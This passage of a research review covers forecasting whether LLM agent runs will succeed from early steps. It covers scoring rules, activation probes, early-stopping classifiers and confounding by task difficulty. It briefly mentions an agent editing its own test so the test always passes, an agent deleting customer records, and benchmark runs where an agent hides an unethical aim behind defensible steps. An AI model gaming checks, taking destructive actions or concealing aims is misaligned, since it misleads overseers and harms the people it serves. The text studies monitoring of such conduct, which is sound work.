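Here F_t is the forecast at step t, T is the number of steps, and the weights w_t are positive numbers that the evaluator fixes in advance. S is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. A familiar example is the squared error (F - Y)² with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports F, the expected squared error is

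q(1 - F)² + (1 - q)F² = q(1 - q) + (F - q)²

The forecaster can't avoid the term q(1 - q), but the other term disappears when F = q. This is true at each step separately, and a good forecast at one step can't make up for a bad one at another, so only the full sequence of true success probabilities gets the best expected score. The forecasts' errors are related because they all concern the same outcome, but the proof takes one step at a time and doesn't require the errors to be independent.

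The quick test shows how this measure differs from others. A truthful forecaster reports 70% after a pass and 20% after a failure. An exaggerating one reports 90% and 10%, and a third reports 50% either way.

| Forecasts after a pass / a failure | Mean squared error | AUROC | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% | 0.190 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.218 | 0.74 | 16 points |
| 50% / 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |

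Exaggerating the forecasts doesn't change AUROC, because their ranking stays the same. Binned calibration error, which compares the average forecast with the success rate within groups of similar forecasts, is the same for the truthful forecaster and the one who always reports 50%. Only squared error gives the truthful forecaster the best score without a tie.

Reducing a run's forecasts to one number before scoring them can reward false reports. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, the true probability starts at 50% and moves to 70% or 30%. A truthful forecaster's two forecasts average 60% or 40%. A forecaster who exaggerates the second forecast to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, which matches the latest true probability and gets a better score.

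The choice of measure also matters with real agents. Raghu and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to state its confidence during 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents. Most of its answers were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating them on separate runs changed AUROC by only 0.01 but raised the logarithmic Trajectory Proper Score by 5.67. The raw confidence had scored far worse than reporting the average success rate every time. The recalibrated confidence scored only 0.008 better than that baseline, so it was still almost no help in predicting which runs would succeed. Much of the 5.67 gain probably comes from the logarithmic rule, which gives a very heavy penalty for near-certain answers that are wrong.

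The default weights can reward inaccurate forecasts when runs differ in length. They favour early steps and depend on the run's final length, so the first steps of a short run get more weight than those of a long one. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 12 steps and half fail after 21. The first step then has a weight of 2/13 in successful runs and 2/22 in failing ones, so a forecaster gets the best expected score at that step by reporting a 63% chance of success, although the true probability is 50%. Raghu and colleagues say that their theorem applies to runs of a fixed length, but a live forecaster doesn't know the length in advance. Giving each step a weight that doesn't depend on the run's final length avoids the problem.

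The score also can't replace revision tests, because Regnier's two systems would get the same total under any such sum of separate scores, even though one makes predictable revisions. Runs that somebody stopped early are harder to score because their outcomes are missing.

### The right model, and an agent that changes

A forecaster needs to know how common each sign is at each point in successful and failing runs, for this agent and this kind of task. Forecasts based on the wrong numbers can still pass the revision tests if those numbers are consistent with one another. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test won't reject the beliefs of someone who reasons correctly about a process other than the one observed. Also checking the forecasts against final outcomes exposes many such errors, but this requires enough finished runs from the same agent.

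The probability of success after a pass also changes if the agent changes. Suppose the agent learns to edit the quick test so that the test always passes, while its real work gets no better. A pass is now equally common in good and bad runs, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 50%. A monitor that still uses the old numbers will raise its forecast to 70% in every run. That predictable 20-point rise shows that something is wrong, but until the outcomes arrive, the developer can't tell whether the agent has improved and the starting forecast was too low, or the later forecast is too high.

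Interventions cause a similar problem. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) trains a forecaster by temporal-difference learning, which enforces the martingale property by adjusting each forecast toward the next one. The paper proves that the only stable result is the base model's true probability of success when acting alone, provided that the latest observation and action contain everything relevant about the past. If a person takes over whenever this forecast is low and rescues some of the runs, the low forecasts will look too pessimistic, even though they may be right about what the agent would have done alone.

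## How well do early steps predict whether a task will succeed?

An early forecast can be more accurate than guessing from the average success rate only if the runs that will succeed start differently from those that will fail. In some experiments published in 2026, a simple program predicts failure from an agent's first action, while in others no signal does much better than guessing until the run is almost over.

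### Signals inside the model and signs in its behaviour

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing text. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as agents in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent had up to 20 steps to make an item by following recipes with several stages. In WebShop, it had up to 10 steps to find and buy a product that matched a request.

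Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each model in each environment. After every action, they took the activations at the action's last token from a single layer and gave them to a *probe*, a simple statistical model that turns activations into a failure score. They trained a separate probe for each round and used it to score only tasks that were not in its training data.

On TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the first round was less predictive. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.591 after the first round and rose to 0.896 after the third, while for Llama-3.2-3B it stayed near chance until after the second round.

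A second scorer used only what an outside observer could record, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, how much it had written and how many earlier replies contained words like "error" or "fail". It was barely better than chance after the first round and became useful around the third or fourth. Adding its features to the probe did not improve the probe's predictions. But these few features leave out most of what an agent did, and after one action there is little behaviour to measure.

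The first round is also not very early in many of the runs. More than a third ended within two rounds, so the first round made up at least half of each of those. A probe that reads the model's state after one action may be detecting only that the task is hard for this model. Testing the probe on new tasks doesn't rule this out, because signs of difficulty can carry over from one task to another.

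### Stopping only the clear cases

A monitor can judge some runs early and let the others finish. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to make evaluations cheaper by ending a run once its result looks certain and recording the predicted result. One classifier estimates the probability of success at every step, and another estimates the probability of failure. The run ends as soon as either probability reaches a threshold. If neither does, the run finishes and the benchmark scores it as usual.

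The classifiers are collections of decision trees that use several hundred features of the prefix. Some features describe behaviour, such as the step of the first edit, the number of repeated commands and whether tests have passed. Others summarise the text of the task, the agent's actions and the replies. For SWE-bench Verified, which includes a correct human fix for every bug, other features measure how much the agent's work overlaps with that fix.

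Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 finished runs from SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (tasks that require many software tools). They tested classifiers on each agent's runs after training them only on runs from other agents. On TerminalBench, they also ran one test that excluded from training every run with the same model as the tested agent, and another that excluded every run with the same scaffolding.

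The table shows the results at the recommended thresholds. In the lower three rows, only the failure classifier stops runs, because the success classifier was reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. The last column compares the resulting ranking of agents with the ranking from full runs.

| Benchmark | Runs stopped | Stopped runs judged correctly | Steps saved | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
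| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 95% | 26% | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 19% | 89% | 25% | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, unseen scaffolding | 11% | 92% | 13% | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 28% | 97% | 23% | 0.994 |

Stopping runs early preserves agents' rankings because few results are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped 35% of runs and misjudged 5% of those, which is 1.7% of all runs, or about 9 of an agent's 500. Some errors favour the agent and others count against it, and the measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Shi and colleagues still advise running agents to completion for published scores.

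The accuracy figures cover only the stopped runs and should be compared with the benchmark's failure rate. If agents fail 80% of the time, stopping runs at random and recording them all as failures would be right 80% of the time. Some of the accuracy may also come from information about the tasks rather than the early steps, since the classifiers are trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark and have access to the task's text.

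When an evaluator stops a run halfway, the work may already be finished. Shi and colleagues describe a coding run in which the agent had to fix a utility that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 it had written a script that reproduced the bug. It made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have recorded a success at step 23. Stopping there would save money in an evaluation, but because the fix had already been made, it doesn't help an owner who wants to know at step 15 whether the agent will find it.

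Failure stops can be late in a similar way. On SWE-bench Verified they ended 14.4% of runs but saved 15.4% of all steps, so the average stop saved slightly more steps than an average run takes. Without the stops, those runs would have been exceptionally long, as happens when an agent keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error. Such a run may be bound to fail well before the classifier is confident enough to stop it.

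Lower thresholds give earlier but less accurate predictions. With both set at 75%, the system stopped 79% of the SWE-bench Verified runs and saved 63% of the steps, and about 88% of its predictions were right. At the recommended threshold, removing the features based on the human fixes reduced the savings only from 26.0% to 24.7% of steps, while removing the behavioural features reduced them to 16.4%. Behaviour can therefore help predict whether a run will succeed when a classifier has enough of it to use.

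In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) controlled for task difficulty by predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. They chose tasks that a model sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and collected 50 runs per task from each of three models. Their predictor, Precog-RM, uses a text encoder to turn each action and reply into a list of numbers. A small neural network then reduces the whole run to a single point. Using a few finished runs of the same task, Precog-RM computes one average point for successes and another for failures. The closer a new run is to the success point, the higher its predicted chance of success.

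With complete runs, and about 33 labeled attempts at each task for comparison, the within-task AUROC was 0.925 to 0.950 on Tau2-Bench and 0.873 to 0.923 on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete by calling software functions. Gill and colleagues then trained a version on runs cut off at random points and let it stop a run once its confidence in either success or failure reached a threshold. With a 90% threshold, it stopped 45% of the Tau2-Bench runs, predicted the result correctly for 84% of those, and avoided 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3 it stopped 37% of runs, was correct for 90% of those, and avoided 16% of steps.

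At a threshold of 80% the savings roughly doubled, but accuracy fell to 74% and 77%. The predictor was therefore somewhat overconfident.

The method failed on AgentClinic, where an agent interviews a simulated patient, may order tests and then gives a diagnosis. Predictions from prefixes were near chance at every threshold, although the predictor also stopped fewer runs there. To find out why, Gill and colleagues took finished interviews and had the same model generate the final diagnosis ten more times. Across the three models, the ten diagnoses were all correct or all wrong in only 40% to 61% of interviews. In 17% to 34%, the chance of a correct diagnosis was between 20% and 80%, even though the interview was over.

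Part of the outcome was therefore still undecided at the last step. Gill and colleagues calculate that this randomness limits even a perfect predictor to an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. That limit is far above chance, so randomness can't explain most of the failure to predict outcomes. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave consistent results in 95% of interviews, so the randomness comes largely from the weaker models rather than from the benchmark.

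Precog-RM also failed to transfer to benchmarks missing from its training data. On complete Tau2-Bench runs, versions trained only on other benchmarks had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82, while the same network with random weights reached 0.83. A developer with a new kind of task would first need to train it on labeled runs of that kind.

Reinforcement learning tests these predictions in practice, because a wrong prediction becomes a wrong reward. Gill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks, ended runs when the predictor was confident, and used the predicted result as the reward. Ordinary training raised the model's success rate on test tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. The most cautious setting reached 35.6% with 10.1% less computation, while a less cautious one used 47.3% less but reached only 31.9%. Results varied by several percentage points across the three training runs for each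 setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Stated confidence and changes of direction

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker early signals in research tasks. They tested five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh, which require persistent web browsing in English and Chinese, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times and could search the web and open pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Runs averaged 31.6 steps on BrowseComp and 13.5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

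At each step, the agent stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also computed four measures from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. They calculated the AUROC of each signal at every tenth of the run's length, using runs of at least 11 steps.

Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85. Classifiers that combined the signals did no better than stated confidence alone. The models were also overconfident. At the halfway point, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

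*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) supports the doubts about stated confidence. In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

The weak result may be partly due to what Li and colleagues asked the agents. In the main experiments, an agent rated how likely its current step was to produce useful information, not how likely it was to answer correctly in the end. In two other prompts, tried on only one model, they asked for the chance of a correct final answer if the agent continued along its present path, and the same late jump appeared. That chance still differs from the probability of success given the prefix, which also counts the continuations in which the agent abandons its path and succeeds by another.

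Agents often abandon their first approach. In one BrowseComp run, an agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates, and combined the two clues only at its fourth step. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over those steps, although it was about to find the answer. Its early confidence scores were for searches that it soon dropped.

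Li and colleagues call this *path switching* and suggest it as a reason early confidence predicts so little. They searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, with averages of 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per run. These are probably undercounts, because the search found only 76% of the switches that human annotators marked in 200 runs and almost never reported a false one.

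If switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome, confidence should become more informative once the agent has settled on its final path. In the five steps before the last detected switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in absolute value for every combination of model and benchmark. By the fifth step after the switch, it rose to between 0.3 and 0.5.

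Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they separated GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by difficulty. The AUROC of stated confidence rose between the step before the last switch and the fifth step after it, from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones.

This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of switching. The steps after the last switch are also nearer the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more information, so confidence might have improved by then anyway. A live monitor also couldn't wait for the last switch, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over. Li and colleagues recommend using confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to try again, whereas *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) restarts coding agents partway through.

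### What could explain the conflict?

The most direct evidence concerns the agent's freedom to change course. Li and colleagues also tested three of the same models on TerminalBench. For these models, the halfway AUROC of stated confidence was 0.58 to 0.59 on the research benchmarks and 0.655 to 0.781 on TerminalBench. An agent that opens the wrong web page can ignore it and search again, but a command may change files in ways that constrain every later step. Agents also switched course less often on TerminalBench than on BrowseComp. On TerminalBench, 50.0% of runs had a detected switch, and the average was 2.1 switches per run.

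Switching can't be the whole explanation, because early confidence was also a weak signal on Humanity's Last Exam, where a smaller share of runs had detected switches than on TerminalBench. The TerminalBench tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would raise a pooled AUROC even if confidence carried no information about the individual attempt.

How well early steps predict success depends on the signal used, even on identical runs. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by reading their prefixes and looking for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence, so the prefixes held information about failure that the stated confidence didn't capture. By the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.933 against the monitor's 0.806.

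This brings the results closer to those of Shi and colleagues, whose classifiers relied mainly on behaviour. The weak early results for word probabilities also agree with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose outside scorer used word probabilities too. Activation probes might do better on long research tasks, but neither study tested them on such tasks.

The studies also score their predictions differently. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs will fail, and 10 of those show an unmistakable early sign while the other 90 runs look alike. A monitor that stops only those 10 is right every time. Its AUROC over all 100 runs is only 0.60, because it ranks those 10 failures correctly but ranks the other 40 no better than chance. A result like the one Li and colleagues report halfway through a run could therefore hide a small group of very predictable failures.

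Stated confidence halfway through a run doesn't seem to predict failure well. When Li and colleagues predicted failure for every run with halfway confidence below 90%, they were right 64% of the time. Predicting failure for every run would have been right 62% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 80%, which should leave only the clearer cases, raised the share of correct predictions to just 68%.

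Task length probably matters as well, since an agent limited to 10 rounds has fewer chances to recover from a bad start than one with 80 tool calls. But early confidence predicted success poorly both on BrowseComp and on the much shorter runs of Humanity's Last Exam, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

The effect of model strength is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. The largest model that Ruan and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, and the smallest that Li and colleagues tested had 27 billion. A weak model may misread the task or the required format at once, while a stronger one makes its mistakes later or corrects them. If so, failure would be easier to predict from the early steps of weak agents. The five larger models show no such trend. Kimi K2.6 had the highest success rate and the highest halfway AUROC, at 0.671, while DeepSeek-V3.2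 had the second-highest success rate and the lowest AUROC, at 0.561. A fair test would apply the same probes to small and large models attempting the same tasks.

Several of the favourable results could come from detecting which tasks are hard rather than which attempts are failing. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs and found that predictions from early steps had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50, which is roughly chance level for telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

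## Do early predictors read the run or only the task?

A predictor can score well without using anything the agent does. In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, one agent made ten attempts at each of two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its within-task AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing, because all ten runs of a task get the same score.

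The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. One pair is the reverse, and the predictor ranks it wrongly. In the other 18, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100.

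### How difficulty alone can produce a high score

Any pooled AUROC splits up in this way:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 - w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same agent. For the Django tasks w is 18%, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. The share shrinks as a benchmark grows, because doubling the number of tasks doubles the same-task pairs but quadruples the total. In 5,000 runs by the open model Laguna-XS.2, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w was 0.07%. If a predictor improved from guessing to perfect ranking on those pairs and ranked all the others as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

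Pooled AUROC includes comparisons between runs of different tasks, so a predictor can raise it by detecting how a run is going or by recognising which tasks are hard. We can't tell from the score alone which of the two raised it.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated information about the task from information about the run in four public collections of repeated attempts. The third column of the table gives the pooled AUROC from scoring each run by how often the same agent's other attempts at the task failed. The last column gives the within-task AUROC of predictors that use the steps so far. It covers only agent-task pairs with both successes and failures, which make up 22% to 41% of all pairs.

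| Collection | Models | Pooled AUROC from other attempts | Within-task AUROC from early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, 80,036 coding runs | Three Llama 3 models | 0.945 | 0.517 at turn 2, 0.543 at turn 5 |
| SWE-rebench, 67,074 coding runs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.974 | 0.49 to 0.50 up to turn 20 |
| LiveClawBench, 6,834 assistant runs | 17 models | 0.894 | 0.498 to 0.542 |
| Latent Programming Horizons, 10,000 coding runs | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | – | 0.513 and 0.509 on average, from internal activations |

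For a brand-new task, there are no results from other attempts, and cruder information about difficulty is much less predictive. A predictor that used only the task's text and the software project's name reached pooled AUROCs of 0.60 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. Reported scores for recent failure predictors are often 0.85 to 0.94. The third column therefore shows how much difficulty could explain, which may be more than it does explain in a given published score.

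Better descriptions of the task close much of the gap. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's labels for difficulty and subject area gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that used the agent's steps reached 0.732 to 0.752. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite an earlier model that reached 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only features of the task.

### Later steps and weaker agents

For some agents, the run becomes more informative as it goes on. With the Llama 3 models, within-task AUROC rose to 0.599 at turn 10 and 0.653 at turn 20. In the fixed group of runs described earlier, it rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth, but the rise after that may partly reflect a change in the group. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, prediction was still at chance at turn 20.

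A predictor trained to rank attempts at the same task did little better early on, scoring 0.547 at turn 5. Training predictors on the wrong comparison therefore doesn't fully explain the weak early results.

The strength of the agent may explain part of the difference between the collections. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 models but below 0.50 for the two strongest. Failures tended to be harder to predict in more capable models, with a rank correlation of -0.66. Each model has only about 59 same-task pairs on average, so chance would typically move a single model's AUROC by about 0.08, and the overall trend is more trustworthy than any one score. The Llama 3 family shows the same pattern, with an AUROC at turn 10 of 0.636 for the smallest model and 0.569 for the largest.

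Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association, because the models differ in more than capability. The five larger models that Li and colleagues tested on research tasks showed no such trend, but those figures were pooled, so differences in task difficulty could have hidden one.

### What is left of the positive results?

The objection applies most directly to Shi and colleagues' predictor, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested its released features on the SWE-rebench runs. The pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Within tasks, it was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run. On the Llama 3 runs, it reached at most 0.57 after five steps.

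In the original tests, the classifiers learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks on which they then judged a new agent, so they could learn which tasks were hard. Shi and colleagues found that removing the features drawn from the task's description hardly changed the savings, but the classifiers may still have relied on the task, because file names and error messages in the agent's steps also identify it. Removing behavioural features caused a larger loss. This doesn't prove that the classifiers could distinguish between attempts at the same task, because a hard task may cause more searching and more errors in every attempt.

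A similar doubt applies to the probes of Ruan and colleagues. Each model made eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four attempts at each of 200 tasks in WebShop. After the first round, pairs of runs on the same task can make up at most 1% of all pairs in TextCraft and 0.5% in WebShop. Differences in task difficulty could produce nearly all of the 0.86 that the best probe reached in that round.

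Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on the activations of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after one, three, five and ten turns. The activations identified the software project almost perfectly in the best case, but hardly separated good attempts from bad ones. In pooled comparisons, the probe for Laguna-XS.2 did worse than a baseline that used only the number of turns and the length of the text so far. At the first turn, the text's length probably depends largely on the task description.

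These tests can't exclude a small effect. For Laguna-XS.2, the probe results rest on 142 tasks with mixed outcomes, and the standard error of the AUROC was 0.0193. At the usual 5% significance level, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.054 here, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The test would probably have detected an AUROC of 0.554 but could easily have missed one of 0.53.

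They also used different models and tasks from Ruan and colleagues, whose small agents may fail in more obvious ways. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose steeply between the first round and the third, although the tasks had not become harder. Some of that rise probably came from what happened in the runs, but a task's difficulty can also become easier to recognise as the agent works on it. The data include repeated attempts, so calculating AUROC within each task could show whether the predictor reads the run or only the task.

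The results of Gill and colleagues largely avoid the objection because they compared attempts at the same task. But their within-task AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 on two benchmarks were for complete runs. For runs cut short, they reported accuracy, which can improve if the predictor knows a task's usual success rate. Their method also had labeled attempts at each task for comparison. The predictors of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had none, and their AUROC was only 0.656 on complete runs by the Latent Programming Horizons agents. Knowing what success and failure look like on a particular task may matter more than the choice of predictor.

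### The same test on mathematical reasoning

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examines reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Studies that probe a model's activations during reasoning report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for predicting whether the answer will be right. Bulut took 192,315 attempts at mathematics problems by the model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was right using only the results of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

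Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of the reasoning, using 128 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had attempted 256 times each. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original study's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. Within problems, the probe did no better than chance at any of ten checkpoints up to token 512.

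Even the pooled AUROC had dropped to 0.586 by token 16. Bulut suggests that the first activations contain traces of the problem, which fade as the model writes. That would explain how a probe can seem to predict the outcome before the model has done any reasoning.

A follow-up analysis did find early signs of failure in three of the 22 problems. Probes trained separately on each of these had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. The model usually solved these three problems, so they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The much more common failures on hard problems were not detectable this early.

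Scoring a run by the results of other attempts at the same task ranks failed runs above successful ones. On the Django task that the agent solved nine times out of ten, a successful run has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the failed run has nine. This happens on every task with mixed results, so the within-task AUROC is 0 instead of 0.50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by giving all runs of a task the same score in within-task comparisons.

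### Information from the future

A test can also give a predictor information that doesn't exist yet. A checkpoint at 25% of a run's final length reveals that length, because a predictor can multiply the turns so far by four. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead cut every run at a fixed number of tokens, their rebuilt predictor had an AUROC of 0.571, almost the same as at a fixed turn, which confirms that the percentage was the problem. Li and colleagues' halfway figures also come from percentage checkpoints, so any error from this source probably makes them too high.

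Fixed checkpoints remove that leak, but each later checkpoint still covers a smaller, selected group of runs. In a small experiment by Bulut, the test set shrank from 34 runs at token 128 to 13 at token 2,048.

Researchers who study time series, such as heartbeat recordings, argued about a similar leak years earlier. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (Wu, Der and Keogh, 2021) criticised two decades of work on classifying a series from its opening part. The people who prepared the standard test data had subtracted the whole series' average from each value and divided by the whole series' standard deviation. A live system can't calculate either figure until the series is over.

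Wu and colleagues showed the effect on a data set that tracks an actor's hand as the actor either draws a gun or points. They moved each test series up or down by a small random amount, about as much as tilting the camera by two degrees would. The accuracy of six early classifiers fell from 87–95% to 59–71%.

Another flaw in the same data set was that the actors followed a metronome, and in most recordings the hand rested at the actor's side for the last second or two. A classifier could ignore that part and appear to have made an early prediction. In the example from Shi and colleagues, stopping the coding run during the 22 steps of testing after its only edit saves time for much the same reason.

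Wu and colleagues also point out that an opening that identifies a pattern in one dataset may be common in other data. A system that listens for "cat" will also respond to "catalog", and it can't take back an action it has already triggered. When they placed the hand movements between long stretches of random data, one published method raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. An agent monitor could have the same problem if its developers test it on runs that fail far more often than those in actual use.

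In their reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) accept that the leak inflated some results and recommend dropping the affected data sets. They add that many methods don't need such data, and that a well-designed system waits when the opening is ambiguous. In their view, researchers should judge a system by its combined penalty for errors and delay, not by the share of the series it needs. This is a good standard for agents too, but if the early steps carry almost no information about the run, a system that follows it will usually wait and save very little. In *Early Classification of Time Series*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) found that the field still lacked a shared way of comparing methods, and tested nine of them side by side.

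### Confidence in an unfamiliar agent

A rule that stops runs at 95% confidence also depends on that number being right for the agent in question. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, checked this using Shi and colleagues' predictor design without the features based on correct fixes. The data covered 4,989 attempts by ten models at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Cao repeatedly trained the predictor on nine models and tested it on the tenth.

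The predictor stopped 2,822 runs and predicted the outcome correctly for 93% of them. When it predicted success, its confidence was on average only 1.9 percentage points too high. For the GPT-5 mini runs it predicted would succeed, however, its confidence averaged 97%, and only 78% of those runs succeeded.

Some of this error comes from differences in how often agents succeed. Cao corrected for that with each model's true success rate, which nobody would know before testing a new agent. Three large errors remained. Confidence in success was still about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 met Cao's standard for persisting when the training models changed. Those two also held up when Cao split the tasks in half or used other thresholds that left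 enough stopped runs to judge. But these checks are less independent than they look because they reuse the same runs, and each estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 rests on only 32 to 40 stopped runs.

Most agents did not have errors of this size. Cao also trained predictors on eight models at a time and tested each predictor on the remaining two models, for all 45 pairs. The calibration errors of the two models typically differed by 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 points for predicted failures. Both were below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of a general problem. An average over all agents would have hidden the few large errors.

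The two persistent errors did not replicate on TerminalBench. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor never became confident enough to predict a success, so the error could not be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted 45 failures and was 6 points too confident, but the 95% interval ran from 11 points too cautious to 26 points too confident. The only clear large error there was for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, where the predictor was too cautious and rated failures about 11 points less likely than they were.

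A predictor that learns task difficulty from other agents could produce errors like the one for GPT-5 mini. If nine models usually succeed at a task, it may predict success for a tenth that usually fails. Consistent with this, wrong predictions of success were more common for models with lower success rates. But most of the error for GPT-5 mini remained after correcting for its overall success rate, so this explanation would have to involve particular tasks. Cao did not test for a cause.

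### When difficulty is the right thing to know

Task difficulty is useful for some decisions. Forecasts of 90% for every run of the first Django task and 10% for every run of the second are calibrated, and their mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. If the steps so far add no information about the outcome beyond the task itself, these forecasts are also the correct success probabilities given the prefix.

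An owner can use early predictors to choose which tasks to send to a stronger model, which Bulut considers consistent with the findings on reasoning traces. The predictors can also guide how to divide a limited budget among tasks. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this worked better than aborting runs. Shi and colleagues want a cheap estimate of an agent's success rate, and correctly predicting failure on a task that the agent always fails helps with that, whether the prediction came from the run or from the task.

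However, a task's difficulty is no reason to restart a run. A fresh attempt at the second Django task has the same 10% chance of success as the current one, and the owner would have to pay again for the steps already taken. Restarting makes sense only if those steps show that this attempt is going worse than a new one would. Within-task AUROC measures how well a predictor can distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed attempts at the same task.

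## How early does harmful conduct show, and do monitors weigh the whole record?

An overseer who can predict whether a task will succeed still doesn't know whether the agent will do harm along the way, as the billing agent did when it deleted customer records at step 31. A monitor can miss such an act because the steps that reveal it haven't happened yet, or because it misjudges steps it has already seen. Waiting for more of the run helps only in the first case.

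### Warning signs before the first bad act

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can foresee a bad act from the steps that lead up to it. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical runs from five areas, including academia, politics and cybersecurity. GPT-5-mini wrote both runs in each pair for the same task, but in the unethical run the agent pursues a hidden aim. In one example, an agent that organises university admissions wants to favour candidates with ties to particular professors. It publishes the criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty, and each of these steps is defensible on its own.

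The runs have 5 to 10 steps. The test cuts each unethical run just before its first openly unethical step and shows the monitor some share of the steps before the cut. Prefix Foresight F1 is the monitor's F1 score at that share. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that are unethical) and recall (the share of unethical runs that the monitor flags). When half the runs are unethical, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667, which is the best score blind guessing can reach.

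The table gives averages over the five areas.

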